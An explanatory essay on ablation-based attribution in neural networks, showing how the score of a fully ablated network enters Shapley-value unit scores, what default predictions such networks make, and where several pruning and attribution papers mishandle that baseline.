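# Ablation baselines in attribution: the reference point set by removing every unit, and what negative contributions mean

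## What removing units measures, and against what

Ablation-based attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for its behavior. A researcher disables part of a trained network, reruns the network on the same inputs, and scores the part by the resulting change in output or performance. Researchers use these scores to explain models, edit them, and decide which parts to prune. They have applied these methods to digit classifiers with a handful of neurons and to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

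Every ablation score compares two versions of the network, so it depends on the version with more units removed as much as on the unit being scored. In the simplest case, that version lacks only one unit. Many methods remove units in groups, however, and their comparisons extend to a network with every scored unit removed. That network's behaviour is easy to overlook because nobody would use it.

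### Units, logits and biases

A small image classifier is enough to fix the vocabulary. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained several to recognise handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 pixels goes in, one hidden layer of between 5 and 200 neurons processes it, and ten numbers come out, one for each digit. Each hidden neuron multiplies the pixel values by learned weights, sums them and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function; the resulting number is the neuron's activation. The output layer turns the activations into ten logits, which are raw scores, and the class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. In a typical classifier of this shape the logit for class c is

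logit(c) = b(c) + w(c,1)·a(1) + … + w(c,n)·a(n)

where a(i) is the activation of neuron i, w(c,i) is the learned weight from that neuron to class c, and b(c) is the output bias, a learned constant that enters the logit whatever the image shows. The biases stay in place when the neurons are gone.

A unit here means any part of a network that receives a score, such as a hidden neuron. Dixit and colleagues also scored the 1,987 filters of a network that generates faces, and the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a routing component selects a few of them for each piece of text. Other researchers score single connections, or attention heads, which are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another.

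### Ablation, coalitions and the value function

Ablating a unit means making its output carry no information about the current input. Researchers usually do this by overwriting the output with another value, called the replacement value. Dixit and colleagues set the activations of their digit neurons to zero, which deletes the term w(c,i)·a(i) from the formula above and leaves the other terms unchanged. Attention heads can be ablated the same way because a layer adds up the contributions of its heads. Zeroing one head's output removes its term from the sum without changing the other heads in the layer, though later layers do change because they use the altered sum. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) zeroes a head's output at every position in the text, so that the head can't still influence the result through an earlier word.

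A researcher can ablate any subset of a network's n units and leave the rest intact. The intact units form a coalition, written S. The full coalition N is the undamaged network, and the empty coalition ∅ is the network with all n units ablated. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so three units give 8 and twenty give about a million.

The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), which the researcher measures when only the units in S are working. It might be accuracy over a test set, accuracy on the digit 9 alone, the network's score in a video game, or one logit on one input.

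### Removing one unit at a time

The cheapest score compares the intact network with a network that lacks one unit:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive score means that the network did worse without the unit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tests this way for induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. The test text contains a random pattern A B C, some filler, and then A B again, so the correct continuation is C. The head's score is the logit of C in the intact model minus the logit of C with the head zeroed.

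Leave-one-out scores are misleading when units can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier has two hidden units and two classes, A and B, and is given an image whose correct class is B. The output biases put A's logit 1 above B's, and each intact unit adds 2 to B's logit. Let v(S) be 1 if the network predicts B when only the units in S are intact, and 0 if it predicts A. With both units ablated, A's logit is higher by 1, so v(∅) = 0. B's logit is higher by 1 with one unit intact and by 3 with both, so v is 1 for the other three sets. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 − 1 = 0, but pruning both units because of those scores would make the network predict A.

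### Averaging over all coalitions

The standard remedy comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value that bears his name in 1953, and it has since become, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, puts it, a central solution concept for cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For networks the players are units. The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S is the change in v when i is restored to S, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes:

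φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, including the empty one. Each weight is the probability that, when units are restored to a fully ablated network one at a time in random order, the units restored before i are exactly those in S. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the members of S can return in |S|! sequences and the units after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences.

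For the two-unit classifier there are only two orders to go through.

| Order of restoring | Change when unit 1 returns | Change when unit 2 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values give each unit half the credit, whereas leave-one-out gave it none. If the bias in favour of A rises from 1 to 3, B beats A only when both units are present. Both leave-one-out scores then jump to 1 and add up to 2, although there is only one correct answer to share out. The Shapley values stay at 1/2 each. That is a more sensible division of credit, but the Shapley values alone don't show whether either unit is enough or both are needed.

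The Shapley values in both cases add up to 1 because of a general property called efficiency. In its exact form:

φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n) = v(N) − v(∅)

When units are added in any single order, their marginal contributions are the steps from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to v(N) − v(∅). Averaging over orders leaves that sum unchanged. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the rule inside a single attention head, with the head's three input channels (queries, keys and values) as the players. Their shares sum to the value with all three active minus the value with none.

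If v measures B's lead over A in the original two-unit classifier, instead of whether the answer is right, then v(∅) = −1, either unit alone gives 1, and v(N) = 3. Each unit adds 2 whether it joins first or second, so both Shapley values and both leave-one-out scores are 2. The two methods agree when units do not interact. The values sum to 4, which is v(N) − v(∅) = 3 − (−1), not v(N) alone.

The Banzhaf value is another such average. It gives every coalition the same weight, and its scores need not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley value is the only average that combines efficiency with three other properties: units with identical marginal contributions get equal scores, a unit that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores.

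Exact calculation requires evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions, so for larger networks researchers sample orders at random. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders of Mixtral's experts, and the computation still took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

### From brain lesions to networks

Neuroscientists were inferring function from brain damage long before artificial neural networks existed. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* traces the experimental method to the French physician Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of animals' brains and found that losing the cerebellum impaired their coordination and balance. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the modern example of the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included most of his hippocampus. Researchers concluded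 that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories.

Most such studies damage one element at a time. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) pointed out that single perturbations often have little visible effect, and that in genetics this may be because of duplicate genes and alternative pathways. This is a biological case of the two-unit problem. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) had already proposed addressing it by treating a set of multiple-lesion experiments as a cooperative game and computing Shapley values. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA).

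Kaufman and colleagues applied it to laser ablations in the worm *C. elegans*, with eight pairs of sensory neurons as the units and success at reaching a chemical attractant as v. They had measurements for 31 combinations of lesions and used a regression to predict the full set of 256. One pair, ASE, ranked as most important for all four attractants in their comparison. Another, ASH, had a negative score, meaning that on average the worms found the attractant better without it. Other experiments had linked ASH to the avoidance of toxic chemicals, which gave the negative score independent support.

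The same analysis works on artificial networks, where nobody has to predict the effects of missing lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Ablating neuron 0 alone had little effect on the score, but that neuron ranked as the most influential under MSA.

The Shapley formula came from game theory with the convention that v(∅) = 0, which Kaufman and colleagues include in their definition of a game. This is natural for a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Under that convention, efficiency reduces to "the scores sum to v(N)", the form given by both Dixit and colleagues and Fakhar and Hilgetag. Fakhar and Hilgetag read each Shapley value as a share of the intact network's 337 points. The short form holds only if the fully ablated network scores zero,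 but a digit classifier that gives the same answer to every image is still right about one time in ten.

### The two choices behind every score

Machine-learning researchers arrived at much the same procedure by removing inputs instead of internal parts. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining a model's predictions differ in only three respects: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are two ways to summarise them. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, partly because removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter together. They wrote about input features, such as a patient's age, but the scheme applies unchanged to hidden units.

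The other two choices come before any averaging, because they determine the numbers that go into the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game until someone has defined what it means for a player to be absent. For hidden units, that definition is the replacement value. Zero, the seemingly obvious choice, can mislead, as the paper shows with an example about inputs. Two equivalent linear models code gender in opposite ways, with male as 0 in the first and 1 in the second. With zero as the replacement, the gender feature of the same man gets a score of 0 from the first model and −10 from the second, though both make the same prediction about him.

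The choice of value function can matter just as much. Dixit and colleagues used accuracy on each digit separately as v. In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, they found neurons that had positive scores for some digits and negative scores for others. The replacement value for each neuron stayed the same, and only v changed.

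## First step: run the network with every unit removed

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value and a value function, measuring v(∅) takes one pass through the test data. Researchers may be tempted to skip this step and assume the result. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, describe the case where all units are gone as "random output, large loss value". Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a network given a blank input, rather than one with missing units, as "predicting essentially nothing".

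In a worked example from Ancona and colleagues, four hidden units together compute the larger of two numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. With all four units removed, the network outputs 0 for every pair of numbers, so "random" is the wrong word for its behavior. Its mean squared error is 50, nine times the error of about 5.6 from always answering 6.67, the average of the larger number and the best answer available without using the input.

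### What still reaches the output

With every hidden activation in the digit classifier set to zero, the logit formula shrinks to

logit(c) = b(c)

The right-hand side does not depend on the image, so the network assigns every image to the same default class, the one with the largest output bias.

*MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST*, an example notebook for multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, does this for a classifier with 32 hidden neurons (MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits). To ablate a neuron, the code sets its weighted sum to zero just before the nonlinear function. That function maps zero to zero, so with all 32 neurons ablated only the output biases remain. With a sigmoid, which maps zero to one half, the same edit would give logit(c) = b(c) + ½·Σ w(c,i). The network would still give the same answer for every image, but it might not be the digit with the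 largest bias.

The network predicts the class with the largest output bias, however small its lead. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If one of ten biases is 0.2 and the rest are 0, the class with the larger bias gets a probability of 12% and each of the others gets 9.8%, but every image is still assigned to that class. A probability of 99% would require a lead of about 6.8. If the network has no output biases, the ten logits tie and the software's tie-breaking rule picks the class. A common rule is to take the first, so the network can appear to favour the digit 0 even though all ten classes have equal probability.

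When the scored units sit in an earlier layer, removing them all means the later layers receive the same values whatever the network's input, so their output is constant too. This assumes that every route from input to output passes through the scored units. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the input still reaches the next layer when what the layer computes is set to zero.

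Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are built this way throughout. Each token (a word or a fragment of one) enters as a vector called its embedding, the layers add their results to that vector, and a final step converts the sum into logits for the next token. If a researcher zeroes every attention head and every feed-forward block, the embedding still reaches the final step. Without attention, no information moves between positions, so each prediction depends only on the current token and, in some models, its position. Each token therefore has its own default prediction. The model predicts the same continuation for "New" whatever words came before, but may predict a different one for "the".

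When only one kind of component is scored, removing every unit leaves the rest of the model running. Dixit and colleagues ablated Mixtral's experts by leaving their contributions out of the computation. With all 256 excluded, the attention layers would still carry information between words, so v(∅) would be the score of an attention-only language model. That score also depends on the task. When they removed only the 40 highest-scoring experts, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from about 65% to zero. Zero is the natural minimum for a task that requires exact free-form answers. Their addition task gives partial credit for matching digits, so a model that always printed the same number could score above zero.

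### Four references that all go by the name of chance

Researchers often compare a badly damaged network with "chance", which can mean guessing uniformly among the classes, guessing each class as often as it occurs, always naming the most common class, or always naming some rare class. If p(k) is the share of test inputs in class k, and q(k) is the probability that the network answers k regardless of the input, its accuracy is Σ p(k)·q(k). The table applies this formula to a test set with 90% of inputs in class A and 10% in class B. Class recall is the share of inputs in a class that the network assigns to that class.

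| Answer given whatever the input | Accuracy | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B with equal probability | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A with probability 90%, B with 10% | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| Always A | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Always B | 10% | 0% | 100% |

An ablated network with 60% accuracy is therefore ten points above chance or thirty points below it, depending on which row the writer uses to define chance. Averaging the two recalls, a common correction for unequal classes, gives 50% in every row, so it hides the differences between rows.

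When the classes are equally common, you can't see them in the accuracy either. If each of ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, Σ p(k)·q(k) equals 10% for any choice of q. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 highest-scoring of 200 hidden neurons from digit classifiers. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights fell to chance level, while those trained without it kept 50% accuracy. The other 160 neurons made no difference to the penalised networks, so removing the top 40 comes close to ablating the whole layer. The damaged network's accuracy would be about 10% whether it scattered its answers over all ten digits or answered 7 every time.

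Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, distinguishes some of these cases. It is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct class), measured in nats. With ten balanced classes, a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A network that always gives one class 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine is also 10% accurate, but its loss is higher. It has a loss of 0.01 on the tenth of inputs it gets right and ln 900, or about 6.8, on the rest, which averages to about 6.1 nats. Whether full ablation produces a "large loss" therefore depends on how confident the default answer is.

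A network can also output the class frequencies as its probabilities without predicting each class that often. If it gives A 90% and B 10% on every input, and the researcher takes the more probable class as the prediction, it predicts A every time and scores 90%. The 82% in the table applies only if the researcher draws predictions at random from those probabilities. The cross-entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, the lowest that any output independent of the input can reach on this test set.

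### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, give some evidence that trained networks end up near that lowest value when they lose their input signal. They define the optimal constant solution as the prediction that minimises the average training loss without access to the input. For a classifier trained on cross-entropy, it is the list of class frequencies in the training data. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as sketches in place of photographs. They measured the shift by training a small classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main model's predictions came to the optimal constant solution.

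Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak signals in the later layers, because the weights there respond mainly to patterns present in the training data. The biases then dominate the output. To see what the biases produce alone, they ran an experiment that is almost exactly a full ablation. They set the whole representation at one of the last layers to zero, in a small digit classifier and in a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both networks, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

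For balanced classes, that solution gives every class equal probability, which is the closest a classifier comes to "predicting essentially nothing". The match is never exact, though, so an ablated network can be very unsure and still assign every input to one class, since a lead of a fraction of a percentage point is enough.

The default also depends on the training objective. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models to predict rewards of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that reverts to it abstains. Ordinary classifiers given the same option almost never abstained, however strange the input.

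Predictions tend to revert to the constant, but there are known exceptions. A digit classifier's predictions were further from the constant on adversarial images, whose pixels had been adjusted to increase a classifier's error, than on normal images. A model that estimates age from faces reverted when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

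Under their theory, the default need not be the most common class. In a simplified two-class network with one output bias, the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine that bias. It reflects the overall class frequencies only if those examples contain the classes in the same proportions as the full training set. If they come mostly from the rare class, the bias can favour that class, as in the last row of the table.

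### Missingness bias in image models

Some of the clearest systematic errors have come from removing parts of the input instead of units inside the network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided each of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, into 196 square patches. They blacked out more and more patches and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image).

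Before masking, the predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With half the patches black, they were concentrated on a few classes that had nothing to do with the photographs, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least conspicuous patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

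The skew persisted in several other convolutional networks, and when the patches were filled with the average colour or random colours. Blurring the patches weakened the skew, but a blurred patch still shows some of what it is supposed to hide. Training a ResNet on images with half the patches missing also reduced the skew. A vision transformer, which handles an image as a set of patches and can leave some out, kept a nearly even spread of predictions.

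These wrong answers make sense because a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword. This limits what the experiment can show about ablated units, since a black patch is still visual input, whereas a zeroed neuron in the last hidden layer adds nothing to any logit. Ablating an early filter is closer to adding a black patch, because many layers still process the resulting zeros. I expect systematic answers in both cases, caused by the biases alone in the last layer and by the biases together with the altered signal in earlier layers.

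Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same kind of skew in medical images. They trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans, then blacked out patches of the scans. Its predictions drifted towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible, even when the masks avoided the central patches most likely to contain it. On a test set of mostly healthy scans, accuracy could stay fairly high despite this drift. Built-in support for missing data did not reliably help, and on two tabular datasets a decision-tree model's own handling of missing values made the bias worse.

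Their remedy corrects the model's logits without changing the model. They fit a matrix W and a vector b so that Wz + b, computed from the logits z of a masked input, gives the class that the model predicts for the intact input. The correction reduced the skew on images, text and tables. But Sridhar and colleagues masked at most 15 of every 16 image patches, so some information always remained. If z is the same for every input, as in the fully ablated digit classifier, then Wz + b is too, so the correction can change the default answer but can't recover the image.

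### Content-free inputs to language models

Language models also have default answers, which researchers have measured by leaving the model intact and removing the content from its input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas a neutral model would have assigned each label 50%.

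They traced such preferences to three sources: labels that are frequent among the examples, labels that come late in the prompt, and words common in the training text. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. On a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability under the content-free input. A review that scores 60% positive then gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative. On a four-way news classification task with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. Such a large gain suggests that the preference seen with "N/A" also affects answers to real inputs.

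"N/A" is not a neutral input, however. *Calibrate Before Use* itself reports that accuracy on film reviews after correction ranged from 69.1% to 79.4%, depending on which supposedly empty text was the reference. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that a single random English word worked better than "N/A" for GPT-J. In *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model judging whether a sentence answers a question leaned towards "entailment" when both were replaced with "N/A", possibly because the two strings match. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) averages over many generated meaningless inputs to avoid depending on any one, and notes that the absence of information differs from a neutral sentiment.

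An empty input also can't substitute for a full ablation. When the digit classifier receives an all-black image, with every pixel at zero, each hidden neuron still has its own bias and produces some activation h(i), so the logits are b(c) + Σ w(c,i)·h(i). Ablating the neurons leaves only b(c). The two default classes may differ, so the only way to find the ablated network's default class is to run it.

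### What to record

The most useful record is the confusion matrix, which counts how often inputs of each true class (the rows) receive each predicted class (the columns). The counts all fall in one column if the network predicts the same class for every input, and fill the whole table if its errors spread over all classes.

The column totals give the distribution of predicted classes. Jain and colleagues summarise it by its entropy, which is zero if every prediction is the same and ln K if K classes are equally frequent. The entropy of the probabilities on a single input is a different quantity, and can be high even when every prediction is the same. Sridhar and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted-class frequencies after ablation from those before. If the ablated network always predicts the same class, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the share of the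 intact network's predictions that fall in that class. For example, if the intact network predicts A 90% of the time and B 10%, "always A" scores 0.11 nats and "always B" scores 2.3. Guessing at random in the original proportions scores zero even though the guesses are unrelated to the input, so the divergence cannot replace the confusion matrix.

Mean confidence, the average probability of the predicted class, distinguishes a default prediction with 12% probability from one with 99%. Comparing the raw logits across inputs is also useful, because any variation means the input still affects the output through some path around the ablated units. In a transformer with every head and feed-forward block ablated, the comparison should be between occurrences of the same token at the same position.

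When every unit is removed, per-class recall and precision can differ widely. The code in *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST* computes precision, the share of images assigned to a digit that really show it. It divides each diagonal entry of a confusion matrix by its row total, which would give recall if the rows were the true digits. But it passes the predictions and the true labels in the opposite order, so the rows are the predicted digits. The two measures should be close for the intact network, which is about 96% accurate. For a network that calls every image a 7, recall on 7 is 100% and precision is about 10%.

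## How the fully ablated score enters each unit's score

The Shapley formula subtracts v(∅) exactly once from each unit's score, in the term for the empty coalition. With S = ∅, the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! becomes (n − 1)!/n!, or 1/n. Random orders lead to the same number: a given unit returns first in one order out of n, and only then does its marginal contribution start from the fully ablated network. Writing that term separately gives

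φ(i) = [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] / n + terms that do not contain v(∅)

If v(∅) rises by δ and v(S) stays the same for every other coalition S, every unit's score falls by δ/n. The n scores together fall by δ, in line with efficiency. The gaps between scores don't change, so neither does the ranking of the units, but a score close to zero can change sign.

If a classifier with ten units is 95% accurate when intact and 10% accurate with every unit ablated, its units' scores add up to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If a researcher sets v(∅) to 0, assuming that a network without units has zero accuracy, each score is 0.10/10 = 0.01 too high and the total is 0.95. A unit with a correct score of −0.004 then gets +0.006, so anyone who prunes only units with negative scores will keep it.

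### Shifting one value or all of them

Subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value also makes the empty coalition's value zero, but it does not change any marginal contribution, because each is a difference between two values and the constant cancels. In the ten-unit classifier, the intact network's value becomes 0.85, and the unit's contribution is still −0.004. The error arises only when someone sets the empty coalition's value to 0 and leaves the other accuracies as measured.

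In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) score the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They correctly define v as accuracy minus the accuracy with all heads removed. The zero point matters because they prune a head if even the upper confidence bound on its score is negative. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the three answers are equally common and the model without heads always gives the same one, its accuracy is 1/3. Setting v(∅) to 0 without subtracting this 1/3 from the other scores would add 0.0023 to every head's Shapley value. The intact model's accuracy on English is 84.1%, so the correct values would average only about 0.0035.

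In practice their estimates never use the fully ablated score. They remove heads in random order and stop each run when fewer than half remain, so the contributions in one run add up to the accuracy lost by removing about half the heads. They chose this cutoff to give more weight to networks that are still mostly intact.

Other ways of averaging are less sensitive to v(∅). The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that lack unit i, and only one of them is empty, so the shift is δ/2ⁿ⁻¹. Leave-one-out uses v(∅) only if n = 1, so the shift is zero for any larger n. The table shows how much each score falls when v(∅) rises by 0.10.

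| Number of units | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | effectively 0 | 0 |

### Why a large network does not make the error small

In the Shapley column, the v(∅) term shrinks as the number of units n grows, but the scores shrink at the same rate. Their average is (v(N) − v(∅))/n, so setting v(∅) to 0 inflates it by the fraction v(∅)/(v(N) − v(∅)), which does not depend on n. This fraction is larger when a constant answer does better on the task.

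| Task | v(N) | v(∅) for a constant answer | Inflation of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally common classes | 0.74 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 equally common classes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 2 classes, always naming the one with 40% of inputs | 0.98 | 0.40 | 69% |
| 2 classes, always naming the one with 60% of inputs | 0.98 | 0.60 | 158% |

Researchers can safely ignore v(∅) on a benchmark with a thousand classes, but in a two-class task, wrongly treating v(∅) as zero can contribute more to each unit's score than the unit itself does.

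### Changing the replacement value changes more than v(∅)

The δ/n rule holds only if no value other than v(∅) changes, as when v(∅) alone is recorded incorrectly. It does not describe a switch from zero ablation to mean ablation. The new replacement value alters every network with at least one unit missing, so v(S) can change for every coalition except the full one.

Those other values do not affect all units equally. For a coalition T with t units, v(T) enters the score of each member with weight +(t − 1)!(n − t)!/n! and the score of each non-member with weight −t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. Raising v(T) therefore raises the members' scores and lowers the non-members' scores. Only the empty and full coalitions have the same weight in every score, because the empty coalition has no members and the full coalition has no non-members.

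Two units are enough to reverse a ranking this way. In the table, the fully ablated network is 10% accurate with either replacement value, and only the accuracy of the half-ablated networks changes.

| | Replacement value X | Replacement value Y |
|---|---|---|
| No unit intact | 10% | 10% |
| Only unit 1 intact | 60% | 50% |
| Only unit 2 intact | 40% | 70% |
| Both intact | 90% | 90% |
| Shapley value of unit 1 | 50 points | 30 points |
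| Shapley value of unit 2 | 30 points | 50 points |

So a researcher who changes the replacement value to get a less awkward v(∅) should expect the units' scores to change by different amounts.

### Truncation in Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied Shapley scores to large image networks. They scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the 2,976 filters of a SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to tell men from women in photographs of faces. They state that the scores add up to V(N), the full performance of the intact network, but the scores their algorithm produces add up to a different total.

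Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm starts from the intact network and removes filters one at a time in random order, replacing each filter's output with its average. It credits each filter with the drop in accuracy when that filter is removed. Once accuracy falls below a threshold v_T, the algorithm treats the network as no longer functional and stops evaluating it. It uses the last measured accuracy from then on, so every remaining filter gets a contribution of zero in that pass.

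Suppose the threshold is 20% and accuracy goes from 74% to 70%, 45% and then 18%. The three removed filters get 4, 25 and 27 points and all the others get nothing. The total is 56 points, which is 74 − 18. In general, each complete pass sums to

V(N) − (first measured accuracy below v_T)

or to V(N) − v(∅) if accuracy never drops below the threshold. The final scores obey this only approximately. To save time, the algorithm concentrates its sampling on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100, so different filters' scores are averages over different passes.

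Ghorbani and Zou justify the truncation by saying that performance with few filters left "degrades to zero or negligible". That is fair for ImageNet, where a constant answer is right about once in a thousand images. Their 20% threshold for Inception-v3 can still leave up to 20 points of accuracy uncredited in a pass, but it makes the algorithm much faster. Removing roughly 10% of the filters at random breaks the network, so the algorithm skips more than 90% of the evaluations in a pass. A filter therefore receives credit only when it is removed early, and its score reflects its effect in networks that still have around 90% of their filters, far from the empty coalition.

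The justification fails for the face classifier because always giving the same answer scores well. The test photographs are split 40–60 between the two classes, so the network scores 60% if it always predicts the larger class and 40% if it always predicts the smaller. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from least to most important, accuracy fell sharply from 60% to 40%, which they attributed to the class imbalance. Switching from always predicting the larger class to always predicting the smaller would produce this drop.

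The paper's threshold for this network is 60%, right at the accuracy of the first default, so small deviations in the sample can determine whether a pass stops there. If the pass continues until the default class switches, one filter gets 20 points in that pass, more than a thousand times the average filter's score. An appendix also gives 10% as the cutoff used in the experiments. That cutoff would hardly ever stop a pass on this network, since neither default's accuracy is that low.

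Ghorbani and Zou also scored the face classifier's filters on PPB, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, where the intact network is 84.9% accurate and a constant answer scores 50%. Using 0 instead of 0.5 for v(∅) would raise every Shapley value by 0.5/2,976, or about 0.00017. They show scores for their face models only as a histogram, but the average must be (0.849 − 0.5)/2,976, or about 0.00012. The error would be larger than both this average and the tolerance of 0.0001 that they allow when separating the top filters from the rest.

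Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm avoids this error because it carries forward a measured accuracy instead of substituting zero. With a threshold of 60%, a pass that ends between 50% and 60% distributes 25 to 35 points, close to the 34.9 points between the intact network and a constant answer. However, their claim that the scores add up to V(N) is wrong. A reader who took it literally would think the filters together contributed 84.9 points, but a constant answer gets 50 of those points without using the photograph. Ghorbani and Zou remove the filters with the most positive or most negative scores, and a uniform shift would not change which filters those are.

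### How pruning papers treat the empty coalition

The same mistake recurs in work on pruning, sometimes next to the correct formula. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, use validation accuracy as v but set the value of the empty coalition to 0, although a classifier with a whole layer removed still gets some answers right. They also worry that efficiency may not hold because adding a unit can lower accuracy. Drops in accuracy can't break efficiency, because the steps from v(∅) to v(N) add up to v(N) − v(∅) whether they go up or down.

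To reduce computation, Adamczewski and Park propose evaluating only coalitions up to a chosen size, on the assumption that large coalitions add little information. This is the opposite of Held and Yang's truncation. Adamczewski and Park's ranking is therefore based on networks with only a few units left, whose outputs are likely to be close to the default class. The behaviour of these nearly empty networks can affect the ranking, although the value assigned to v(∅) still can't.

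Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, correctly state that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), and describe the network without the layer as having "random performance". A few lines later they write the first unit's marginal contribution as v({1}) − v(∅) = v({1}), which drops v(∅). Their worked example does subtract v(∅). A layer of three units gives 90% accuracy when intact and 10% with all three removed, and unit 1 contributes 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 points in the six possible orders, for an average of 25. They give 25 for unit 2 and 30.3 for unit 3, but the score for unit 3 should be 30 for the three to sum to 80. Without that subtraction, unit 1's two contributions of 45 would become 55 and its average would rise to 28.3. The other two scores would become 28.3 and 33.3, and the total would be 90.

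One of their methods for approximating the scores assumes that v(∅) is 0. It fits the scores by regression so that the scores in each coalition add up as closely as possible to that coalition's accuracy, with a very large weight on the full coalition. The empty coalition has no scores to add, so its fitted value is 0 regardless of the network's accuracy with every unit removed. With replacement value X from the two-unit table, the regression has to make φ(1) + φ(2) equal 90 while keeping φ(1) close to 60 and φ(2) close to 40. The best fit is 55 and 35, while the correct values are 50 and 30. Each is too high by 10/2, as the δ/n rule predicts. Subtracting v(∅) from all accuracies before the fit removes the error.

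Adamczewski and colleagues prune the units with the smallest scores in each layer, so the shift doesn't change which units they prune. They also mention that the regression can include a penalty that pushes small scores to exactly zero. The shift would matter in that case, because the penalty depends on each score's distance from zero.

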